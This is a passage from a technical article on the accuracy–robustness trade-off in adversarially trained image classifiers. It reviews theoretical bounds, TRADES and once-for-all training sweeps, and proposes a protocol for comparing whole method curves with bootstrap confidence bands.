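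A period without improvement is weak evidence of a limit. No model from 2022 raised the envelope at any of the three requirements, but models from 2023 raised it by 4.5 to 6.9 points. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, so the lack of improvement since then may only mean that nobody has submitted a better model.

### A case with a known limit

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the frontier slopes downwards for some distributions, using an artificial problem simple enough to work through in full. Each input belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

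With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.08 can subtract 0.08y from every weak feature, which moves the mean of the average to −0.04y. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of the first feature.

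A classifier that follows only the first feature therefore has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. One that follows the average has nearly 100% and nearly 0%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier with clean error rate e,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

The proof starts by splitting the clean error into two parts. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is wrong. Then

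$$e=p\,u+(1-p)\,v.$$

Now suppose the attacker reverses the weak features. Consider an attacked input of class +1 whose first feature is right. Its first feature is +1 and its weak features have mean −η. A clean input of class −1 whose first feature is wrong has exactly the same distribution, so the classifier can't tell the two apart. Whenever it answers "+1", it is right about the attacked input and wrong about the clean one. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs with a right first feature equals v, its error rate on clean inputs with a wrong one. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a wrong first feature equals u. Its overall accuracy under this attack is

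$$p\,v+(1-p)\,u\;\le\;p\,v+\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,u\;=\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,v+p\,u\big]\;=\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

The inequality holds because p is at least one half, which makes p²/(1 − p) at least as large as 1 − p. The bound follows because robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any particular attack. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how much data its developer had.

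With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

These limits are attainable. Suppose a classifier follows the first feature unless the average of the weak features points the other way by more than about 0.032. On the 5% of clean inputs where the first feature is wrong, the classifier follows the average instead 80% of the time, so clean accuracy is 95% + 4% = 99%. Under attack, it also follows the average 80% of the time when the first feature is right, so robust accuracy is 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

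Researchers who don't know the distribution might train three classifiers. One follows the first feature, and the other two average only some of the weak features. Averaging 2,500 weak features gives 97.7% clean accuracy and 2.3% robust accuracy, while averaging 3,600 gives 99.2% and 0.8%. No classifier dominates another, so all three are corners of the envelope.

| Required clean accuracy (%) | Best possible robust accuracy (%) | Convex hull of the three (%) | Staircase of the three (%) |
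|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 76 | 72.5 | 2.3 |
| 97 | 57 | 49.9 | 2.3 |
| 99 | 19 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

Every accuracy in this collection is exact, yet at a requirement of 96% the staircase is almost 74 points below what is possible. The hull is much closer there, but at 99% it reaches only about a quarter of the possible height. The researchers could not tell from the plot that a better classifier exists.

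### The dispute over photographs

Researchers dispute whether photographs resemble this artificial problem. Tsipras and colleagues argue that they may. They trained ordinary linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s using only the pixels most correlated with the answer. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. They also found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when the networks had the full training set. One would expect this if ordinary networks use extra data to learn from weak features that robust networks have to ignore.

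People are an obvious counterexample to the idea that the envelope shows a limit on what is possible, since they recognise photographs well and tiny perturbations rarely mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people don't.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is a fault of current training methods. Their proof assumes only that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. It uses a classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the result is still within r of an image of its own class and more than r from every image of any other class, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%.

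Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54/255. The proof requires a separation of just over 16/255 for the usual budget of 8/255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. The other datasets were also well separated, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet the assumption that classes are separated, because normal distributions with different means overlap.

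The weak point in Yang and colleagues' argument is the step from a sample to the distribution, especially in high dimensions. They acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the artificial problem above, with its 10,000 weak features, any two will almost certainly differ a lot in at least one feature. The closest pair from opposite classes will therefore be more than 4 apart, at least 50 times the attacker's budget. Yet a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem can still have at most 19% robust accuracy.

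The networks Yang and colleagues trained are better evidence for their view. Plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 93.45% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on the training images but only 43.51% on the test images. The network was therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but this did not generalise to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and its robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

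*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to how robustness is defined. The usual robust error penalises a model whenever its answer changes within the perturbation budget. But the true probability that a picture shows a cat may itself change slightly when the picture does, so even a model that reports the true probabilities everywhere doesn't minimise this error. The paper instead defines robust error by how far the model's output is from the true probabilities at each perturbed picture. Under this definition, a model that reports the true probabilities everywhere is optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

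This is a reasonable way to define the training goal, but it can't change the frontier for robust accuracy as leaderboards measure it, and the resulting models still show a trade-off there. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 from this paper, trained with one million synthetic images, at 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. The 2021 recipe, with the same architecture and number of synthetic images, has 0.47 points less clean accuracy and 0.85 points more robust accuracy, so neither dominates. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, the newer method is ahead by 1.28 points on clean accuracy and 0.31 points on robust accuracy.

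### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

A third possibility is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but training can't find it with a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed problems with this property in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Each input has d − 1 strong features, each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table with no pattern to learn assigns a class to every combination of them. One last feature gives the class directly, but it is so small that an attacker can set it to zero.

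A classifier that follows the last feature has 100% clean accuracy but no protection against the attacker. Someone who knew the table could ignore that feature and get 100% clean and robust accuracy. A learner sees only the combinations in its training data and has to guess the rest. With 50,000 examples, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 23 features, which give about 4.2 million combinations, and the learner sees at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible tables, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

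An envelope of trained models would look much the same here as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with accurate models that are fragile. The fragility is unavoidable in their problem, but here the best-possible frontier is at 100% accuracy and 100% robustness. Training more models on the same data would hardly bring the envelope closer to it.

Prach and Lampert also proved that enough data always solves the problem if a robust classifier exists, but the number of examples in their guarantee is exponential in the number of features. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and a budget of 8/255, that number has about 3,700 digits. This is a worst case, and photographs are much more regular than a random table. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robustness, and they conclude that the amount of data is the main factor. On the leaderboard,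 external data likewise improved both the accuracy and the robustness of the same network. Current CIFAR-10 models therefore seem to be limited by data well before they reach any unavoidable trade-off, although one could still exist at higher levels of accuracy and robustness.

### Ceilings from optimal transport

A limit on what is possible would have to hold for every classifier, including those nobody has trained. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a way to compute such a limit for two classes. If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them. The classifier gives that image a single label, so it gets at most one of the two original images right.

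Take k images from each class and pair up as many of these confusable images as possible, using each image only once. Every pair costs the classifier at least one error. With M pairs,

$$\text{minimum error under attack}=\frac{M}{2k}.$$

This is an equality, because some classifier makes no more errors than that. For example, if at most 300 of 1,000 cats can be paired with 300 of 1,000 dogs, the best robust accuracy on these 2,000 images is 85%. The name comes from optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for moving an image to a counterpart within 2ε and 1 for any longer move. Pydi and Jog (2019) derived the same formula with a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

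For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the ceiling on robust accuracy is 100%, so it doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes and found a minimum error of zero for ℓ∞ budgets up to about 0.2, or 51/255. Pydi and Jog found that the minimum error for another pair of classes was still zero at 40/255. The best measured model is 26 points below the ceiling, though it has to distinguish ten classes rather than two.

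The gap is larger still for ℓ2 perturbations. Bhagoji and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on their two CIFAR-10 classes. Training did not converge at budgets above 1.5, while the minimum error that Pydi and Jog report for their pair of classes is still zero at a budget of 3.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to any number of classes. The method must now consider larger groups of images as well as pairs, because the attacker may be able to turn three images from three classes into the same picture. It lists every group that can be made to share a picture, then uses a linear program to find the highest average probability of a right answer, given that the probabilities within a group can add up to at most 1. If three images share a picture, a classifier can get at most one of them right on average.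 If each pair shares a picture but no picture is shared by all three, a classifier that answers at random can get each image right half the time, for an average of 1.5 right out of three.

At a budget of 8/255, this refinement can't lower the ceiling for the CIFAR-10 training set. Yang and colleagues found that images from different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so an attacker would need a budget of at least 27/255 to turn two of them into the same image.

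All of these ceilings strictly apply only to a finite list of images. For the whole distribution they are valid on average but may be far too high, because a classifier that can adapt to the list does at least as well on it as any fixed classifier. Pydi and Jog warn that the true minimum error may not be zero. For a more informative estimate, they replaced each image with noisy copies, using noise with a standard deviation of half the mean distance between images of the two classes. The minimum error at an ℓ2 budget of 3 then rose from 0 to at least 25%. But this limit applies to classifying the noisy copies, and with that much noise even the best classifier would confuse two images at the mean distance 16% of the time without any attack. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to the minimum error on clear photographs.

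### Extrapolating a ceiling from trained models

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict the ceiling from a collection. They are the group that trained WideResNet-94-16. For the prediction they trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

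$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

L is a loss on test images that combines clean and attacked performance, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving only E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, then extrapolated to unlimited, perfectly realistic images. The predicted loss corresponds to a plateau near 90% accuracy under a PGD attack.

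The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that were not used to fit it. The scaling laws also suggested that the previous record model was too large for the compute used to train it, and a network with less than a third as many weights then beat it by 0.9 points with the same training compute.

The plateau is much less certain. Training WideResNet-94-16 took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many. Their methods also give incompatible results for the lowest possible loss. In the simpler one, they fitted a power law with no constant term to the lowest loss at each level of computing, an envelope of training curves. For one of the image generators, this law predicts a loss of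 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, but the formula with E puts the lowest loss reachable with any amount of computing at 0.56. Whether there is a plateau at all therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

Even an accurate extrapolation would give the limit only for WideResNets trained with one recipe. Another architecture or training method could have a higher limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent support by testing people. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that WideResNet-94-16 got wrong. If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. In some images, the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal.

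The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but they measure different things. The attack targeted the network, so one that targeted people might lower their accuracy further. The three participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images without perturbation, so the attack doesn't explain all of their errors.

Human accuracy isn't an upper limit for classifiers either. If an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a cat to people, "horse" still counts as the right answer when robust accuracy is measured. A classifier could in principle give that answer as long as no real photograph of a cat is close to the perturbed picture. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, a picture within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 test image is at least 48/255 from every training image of another class.

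It is reasonable to doubt that a classifier should answer "horse" in such a case. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because people could no longer reliably recognise the original class, and they propose removing these images from the test. Without them, WideResNet-94-16 has 79.49% robust accuracy and the estimate for people is 96.46%. The revised test is probably a better measure of how far networks are behind people, but its best-possible frontier differs from the one that the leaderboard's envelope approximates.

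## How to measure the trade-off that one method offers

To measure how accuracy and robustness change with one defence's robustness setting, a developer has to run that defence at several settings, keep everything else fixed, and plot its method curve. Neither an envelope nor a theoretical ceiling predicts these changes. Few papers plot a method curve, although many defences have a setting designed to vary the trade-off.

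### The weight in TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built TRADES around such a setting. They start by splitting the robust error. A classifier fails on an image under attack either because it misclassifies the unmodified image, or because it classifies that image correctly but some allowed perturbation changes the answer. The robust error is therefore the clean error plus a "boundary error". TRADES replaces each part with a smooth loss and puts a weight β on the second:

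$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(p_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows the more they differ. The original paper writes the weight as 1/λ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change an attack causes in the output, and doesn't use the correct label.

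Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, while a second network gives it 0.8 and 0.7. The first term of the loss is 0.105 for the first network and 0.223 for the second, and the divergences are 0.226 and 0.026. The first network has the lower total loss only when β is below about 0.6.

Very large values of β are useless, because the divergence penalty is zero for a network that gives the same output for every image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1 whose class alternates in stripes of width ε. As β approaches zero, TRADES tends to a classifier that follows the stripes, which has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. As β grows without limit, it tends to one that always gives the same answer, which has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy.

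They also published a full sweep, for which they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of the trade-off weight and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 ± 0.06 | 26.53 ± 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 ± 0.22 | 37.71 ± 0.67 |
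| 0.4 | 87.91 ± 0.29 | 41.50 ± 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 87.50 ± 0.16 | 43.37 ± 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 87.11 ± 0.21 | 44.17 ± 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 87.01 ± 0.28 | 44.68 ± 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 85.22 ± 0.05 | 48.22 ± 0.07 |
| 3.0 | 83.82 ± 0.41 | 49.67 ± 0.32 |
| 4.0 | 82.90 ± 0.22 | 50.25 ± 0.19 |
| 5.0 | 81.72 ± 0.03 | 50.64 ± 0.33 |

No setting beats another on both clean and robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by about 0.16 points for each point of robust accuracy gained, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points for each point gained. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on the task.

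The measured trade-off also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Hou and Liu trained TRADES on the same architecture as the original sweep and tested it with the same number of PGD steps. One of their settings gave 91.49% clean accuracy and 3.31% robust accuracy, whereas the original sweep has 26.53% robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy. Hou and Liu trained for twice as many epochs and used a tenth of the weight decay in the TRADES code, and either change could explain the difference. It is therefore risky to use a curve from one paper as a baseline for another.

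Certified training has a comparable setting. Attacks tend to underestimate the worst-case loss, while interval bounds tend to overestimate it. Some methods train on a blend of the two:

$$L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is interval bound propagation. The true worst-case loss lies between the two, so for each image some α would make the blend exactly right, but nobody knows which. Raising α usually makes a network easier to certify and lowers its clean accuracy. A sweep of α should plot certified accuracy and use the same verifier at every setting. (For randomized smoothing, one can sweep the noise level σ in the same way.)

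### A frontier over one defence's settings

Zimmer and colleagues define the frontier of a single defence formally. Let Ω be the set of settings to compare, and let CA(ω) and RA(ω) be the two accuracies at setting ω. If "dominates" has its usual meaning, the frontier is

$$\mathrm{PF}(\Omega)=\{\,\omega^{*}\in\Omega\;:\;\text{no }\omega\in\Omega\text{ dominates }\omega^{*}\}.$$

This is a method curve without its dominated settings. The definition is sound, but the result depends on how many settings Ω contains. Zimmer and colleagues compare a defence that always adds noise with their own version, which has a confidence threshold as a second setting. They tried six noise levels and eleven thresholds, so their version had 66 settings and the baseline had 6. For two other defences the numbers were 77 and 7. A threshold of 1 reproduces the baseline, so the larger set includes the smaller one,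 and its frontier could not have been lower than the baseline's even if the threshold had no effect.

Their measurements are also noisy enough for this to matter, because a frontier keeps the highest values. For one defence on CIFAR-100, which compresses each image slightly, they list robust accuracies of 79%, 47%, 90%, 51%, 94%, 85%, 49% and 85% as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, while clean accuracy changes by only three points. With 100 images the standard error is at most 5 points, so sampling can't explain jumps of 40 points, and the attack must have been unreliable.

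Two other features limit what these curves can be compared with. First, the attackers can only submit images, up to 20,000 per attack on CIFAR-10, and see the predicted class. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that most randomised defences fail against attackers who know the weights, so a curve for such attackers could be much lower. Second, robust accuracy covers only images that the undefended network classifies correctly. One ImageNet setting can therefore have 81% clean accuracy and 97% robust accuracy, which would be impossible if both used the whole test set.

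### Networks that take the trade-off as an input

A network trained with one fixed weight learns one fixed trade-off, as *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) points out. A sweep of ten weights therefore normally takes at least ten training runs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, reduced this to one run by making the weight an input to the network. Their loss is

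$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{attack}},$$

and they draw a new λ for every training image from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. They encode λ as a list of 128 numbers. Small additional networks convert this list into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features. After training, the user picks λ, and the same weights behave more accurately or more robustly.

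The first version didn't work well. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, changing λ from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy between 61.8% and 62.6% and clean accuracy below 94%. Wang, Chen and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, because ordinary training and adversarial training produce internal signals with very different means and variances. They gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for every other value. A single network could then move from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy.

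They compared this network with plain adversarial training, run separately for each λ. The adjustable network's curve was close to the separate models' curve on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a third dataset, and in places above it. It also did about as well as separate models at values of λ not used in its training, such as 0.15 and 0.7. But they tested robustness only with PGD, using 7 or 20 steps, and two simpler gradient attacks, and did not run AutoAttack.

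That omission could matter a great deal. Hou and Liu's network takes the expected perturbation budget as its input and uses a similar scale-and-shift mechanism. They tested it with both PGD and AutoAttack, and the two attacks lead to opposite conclusions. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
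|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, trained at 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 | 26.78 |
| Separate, trained at 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 31.29 |
| Adjustable, with the input for 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 | 25.28 |

Under PGD, the adjustable network dominates the separate network trained at 8/255, but under AutoAttack the separate network trained at 4/255 dominates it. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the adjustable network is 13 points less robust under AutoAttack than the separate network trained at 8/255. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best separate network at every budget under every attack, but in their own AutoAttack results it does worse at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on both architectures.

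### Single points in recent papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim to improve the trade-off, but their main comparisons mostly give one point per method. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and repeatedly averages their weights. The mixing ratio would be a natural setting to sweep, but the main CIFAR-10 table gives only one result per architecture for the clean-and-robust version. On ResNet-18, that version has 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.88% and 40.32% for TRADES.

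That comparison uses TRADES only at β = 1, a setting that favours clean accuracy. In the original TRADES experiments on a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. A similar change here would make TRADES the more robust method, and neither method would be better on both measures. Wang, Mo and colleagues' final network is also a running average of weights, which may account for some of the gain. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging alone raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by six points.

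*Robust Alignment* ranks methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. In one table, its method scores 42.09 on CIFAR-100, higher than all nine earlier methods, but it dominates only three of them. The other six offer different trade-offs. The mean is the expected accuracy when attackers perturb exactly half of all inputs, which few users would assume. A model with no robustness can also score well. Hou and Liu's undefended ResNet-18, with 75.42% clean and 0.01% robust accuracy, would score 37.7, almost as high as one of the nine defences. *Robust Alignment* also uses a harmonic mean, which avoids this problem because it is close to zero whenever either accuracy is.

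The paper's best evidence comes from a version of its method built on the code of an earlier defence, ReBAT. This version has 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT. This is evidence of an improvement near that point, but the two methods' trade-off curves could still cross elsewhere.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) comes slightly closer to a curve by giving two points for ReBAT. A larger training budget lowered ReBAT's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised its robust accuracy by only 0.19 points. The paper's own method has one point in that comparison, with 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy, which dominates both ReBAT points. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) sweeps its own weight between clean and robust accuracy and finds, as usual, that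 robustness rises as clean accuracy falls. To show a better trade-off, a paper would have to sweep the competing methods as well, but these often appear at a single conventional setting, such as the β = 6 that *SORA* (2026) uses for TRADES throughout.

### A protocol

A fair comparison of method curves could go as follows.

1. **Fix the architecture, training data and compute.** If one method needs two networks or extra passes over the data, count that as part of its compute.
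2. **Give each method the same tuning budget.** Let each one try the same number of learning rates, weight decays and so on at every trade-off setting. Space the trade-off settings by the clean accuracy they produce. In the TRADES sweep, the four weights from 0.4 to 1 cover less than one point of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rises by 11 points between 0.1 and 0.2.
3. **Train several random seeds.** Once tuning is over, retrain the chosen configuration at each setting from at least three new starting points, and keep every run.
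4. **Choose on held-out data.** Use images outside the test set to pick checkpoints, tuning values and trade-off settings. If some chosen settings dominate others on the test set, the optimistic and pessimistic fronts show how much this matters.
5. **Evaluate once, with strong attacks.** Run AutoAttack on every final model, and add an attack designed for the defence if it has unusual components. For an adjustable network, assume the attacker knows the input setting, and measure both accuracies at the same setting.
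6. **Report whole curves.** Include dominated settings, uncertainty bands and the total number of models trained, including those from tuning.

Pan and Yao's benchmark already follows most of this, but its main tables have one row per method, so the sweep is missing.

### A band for a whole curve

Ordinary error bars are too narrow for a whole curve. If each of five settings has its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all five intervals contain the true values only 77% of the time. A reader looking for where one method wins along the curve needs a band that contains the whole curve 95% of the time. Both accuracies also vary from run to run, so each point can move sideways as well as up and down.

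Resampling, or bootstrapping, handles both problems. An evaluator first averages the results across seeds at each setting and connects the averages by a rule chosen in advance. C(a) is the height of this curve at clean accuracy a. The evaluator then creates a new test set by drawing images at random from the old one, with replacement, and uses the same draw for every model. The evaluator also resamples the seeds within each setting, redraws the curve, and repeats this resampling a few thousand times. This requires only a record of which images each model got right, with no new training or attacks.

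Let C_b(a) be the b-th redrawn curve, and s(a) the standard deviation of the redrawn heights at a. For each b, find the largest deviation anywhere along the curve:

$$M_b=\max_a\frac{|C_b(a)-C(a)|}{s(a)}.$$

The band is C(a) ± k·s(a), where k is the 95th percentile of the M_b. For a single point k would be about 1.96, and for five independent points about 2.57.

The way to compare two methods is to build the band around the difference between their curves. The effect of images that are easy or hard for both methods then largely cancels out, whereas it remains if one checks whether two separate bands overlap. The band is less reliable when there are few seeds. With three per setting, resampling understates the standard deviation between seeds by about 18%, so five or more would be better.

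### Two methods with five settings each

Suppose a team compares two invented methods, A and B, on one architecture. Every setting gets four tuning runs and then three final runs, for a total of 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 trained models. At A's third setting, the final runs give clean and robust accuracies of 90.7 / 45.4, 91.2 / 46.1 and 91.1 / 46.5. The team plots their average, 91 / 46, and not the best run. The full set of averages is:

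| Setting | Method A (clean / robust, %) | Method B (clean / robust, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mildest | 95 / 20 | 93 / 15 |
| 2 | 93 / 38 | 90 / 36 |
| 3 | 91 / 46 | 87 / 54 |
| 4 | 89 / 48 | 84 / 57 |
| 5, strongest | 85 / 50 | 81 / 59 |

Within each method, no setting dominates another. Among all ten settings, A's fifth and B's first two are dominated, which leaves four from A and three from B. The next table uses straight lines between each method's neighbouring points. Choosing at random between two neighbouring settings can reach any point on the line between them. The joint envelope is the convex hull of all ten points.

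| Required clean accuracy (%) | A | B | Joint envelope | Envelope above A | Envelope above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 38 | 15 | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| 91 | 46 | 29 | 46 | 0 | 17 |
| 90 | 47 | 36 | 48 | 1 | 12 |
| 89 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| 88 | 48.5 | 48 | 52 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 87 | 49 | 54 | 54 | 5 | 0 |
| 84 | 50 | 57 | 57 | 7 | 0 |
| 81 | 50 | 59 | 59 | 9 | 0 |

Averaged over all requirements from 81% to 93%, the envelope is 4.2 points above A and 6.0 above B. It is above both between 87% and 91%. At 88%, the envelope is at 52%, which comes from running A's third setting a quarter of the time and B's third setting the rest of the time. A user who can deploy both networks and accept random answers gets that 52%, while a developer who has to commit to one method gets at most 48.5%.

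If the curves were staircases instead of straight lines, the joint envelope would equal the better method at every requirement. Reading its slope as one method's trade-off would still be misleading. On the straight-line curves, relaxing the requirement from 91% to 84% raises the envelope by 11 points, A by 4 and B by 28.

Suppose the band around the difference between the two curves is ±2 points everywhere. B is 6 points behind A at 89% and 5 points ahead at 87%, so both results hold. At 88% the difference is half a point, so the team can't say which method is better there.

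### The cost, and cheaper versions

The main objection to this approach is the computing time it takes. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one run of multi-step adversarial training with weight averaging on a ResNet-18 took 7,027 seconds, so 70 such runs would take about 137 hours of GPU time. Many groups could manage that, but ResNet-18 is a small network and the benchmark uses small images. Almost no one has the computing power to train 35 copies of WideResNet-94-16 to get one method's curve.

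Tuning the learning rate and weight decay at only one setting per method, and reusing them at the others, would cut the example from 70 runs to 38, or 74 hours. This assumes that the best values don't change along the curve, which the team could check by tuning at one more setting.

Fewer settings may also be enough. If Zhang, Yu and colleagues had trained TRADES only at weights of 0.1, 1 and 5, straight lines between those three results would have come within 1.6 points of six of the other seven results and within 3.8 points of the seventh. A line between only the two end settings would have been more than 7 points too low in the middle.

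Single-step training is faster still. LIET, one of the most robust single-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark, took 2,605 seconds per run, so 70 runs would take about 51 hours. But the resulting curve would be for single-step training, and the multi-step version of a defence may have a different trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

An adjustable network needs only one run per seed for the whole curve, so the example would take 14 runs if both methods had adjustable versions. Given Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results, the team should also train separate networks at two or three settings and attack them in the same way. If the adjustable network performs much worse than the separate networks, its curve describes the adjustable version and not the method it is based on.

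Groups that lack the resources to do any of this can still publish the models they discarded during tuning, with a record of which test images each one classified correctly under attack. These models are already trained, and others could use the results to fill in part of the curve.
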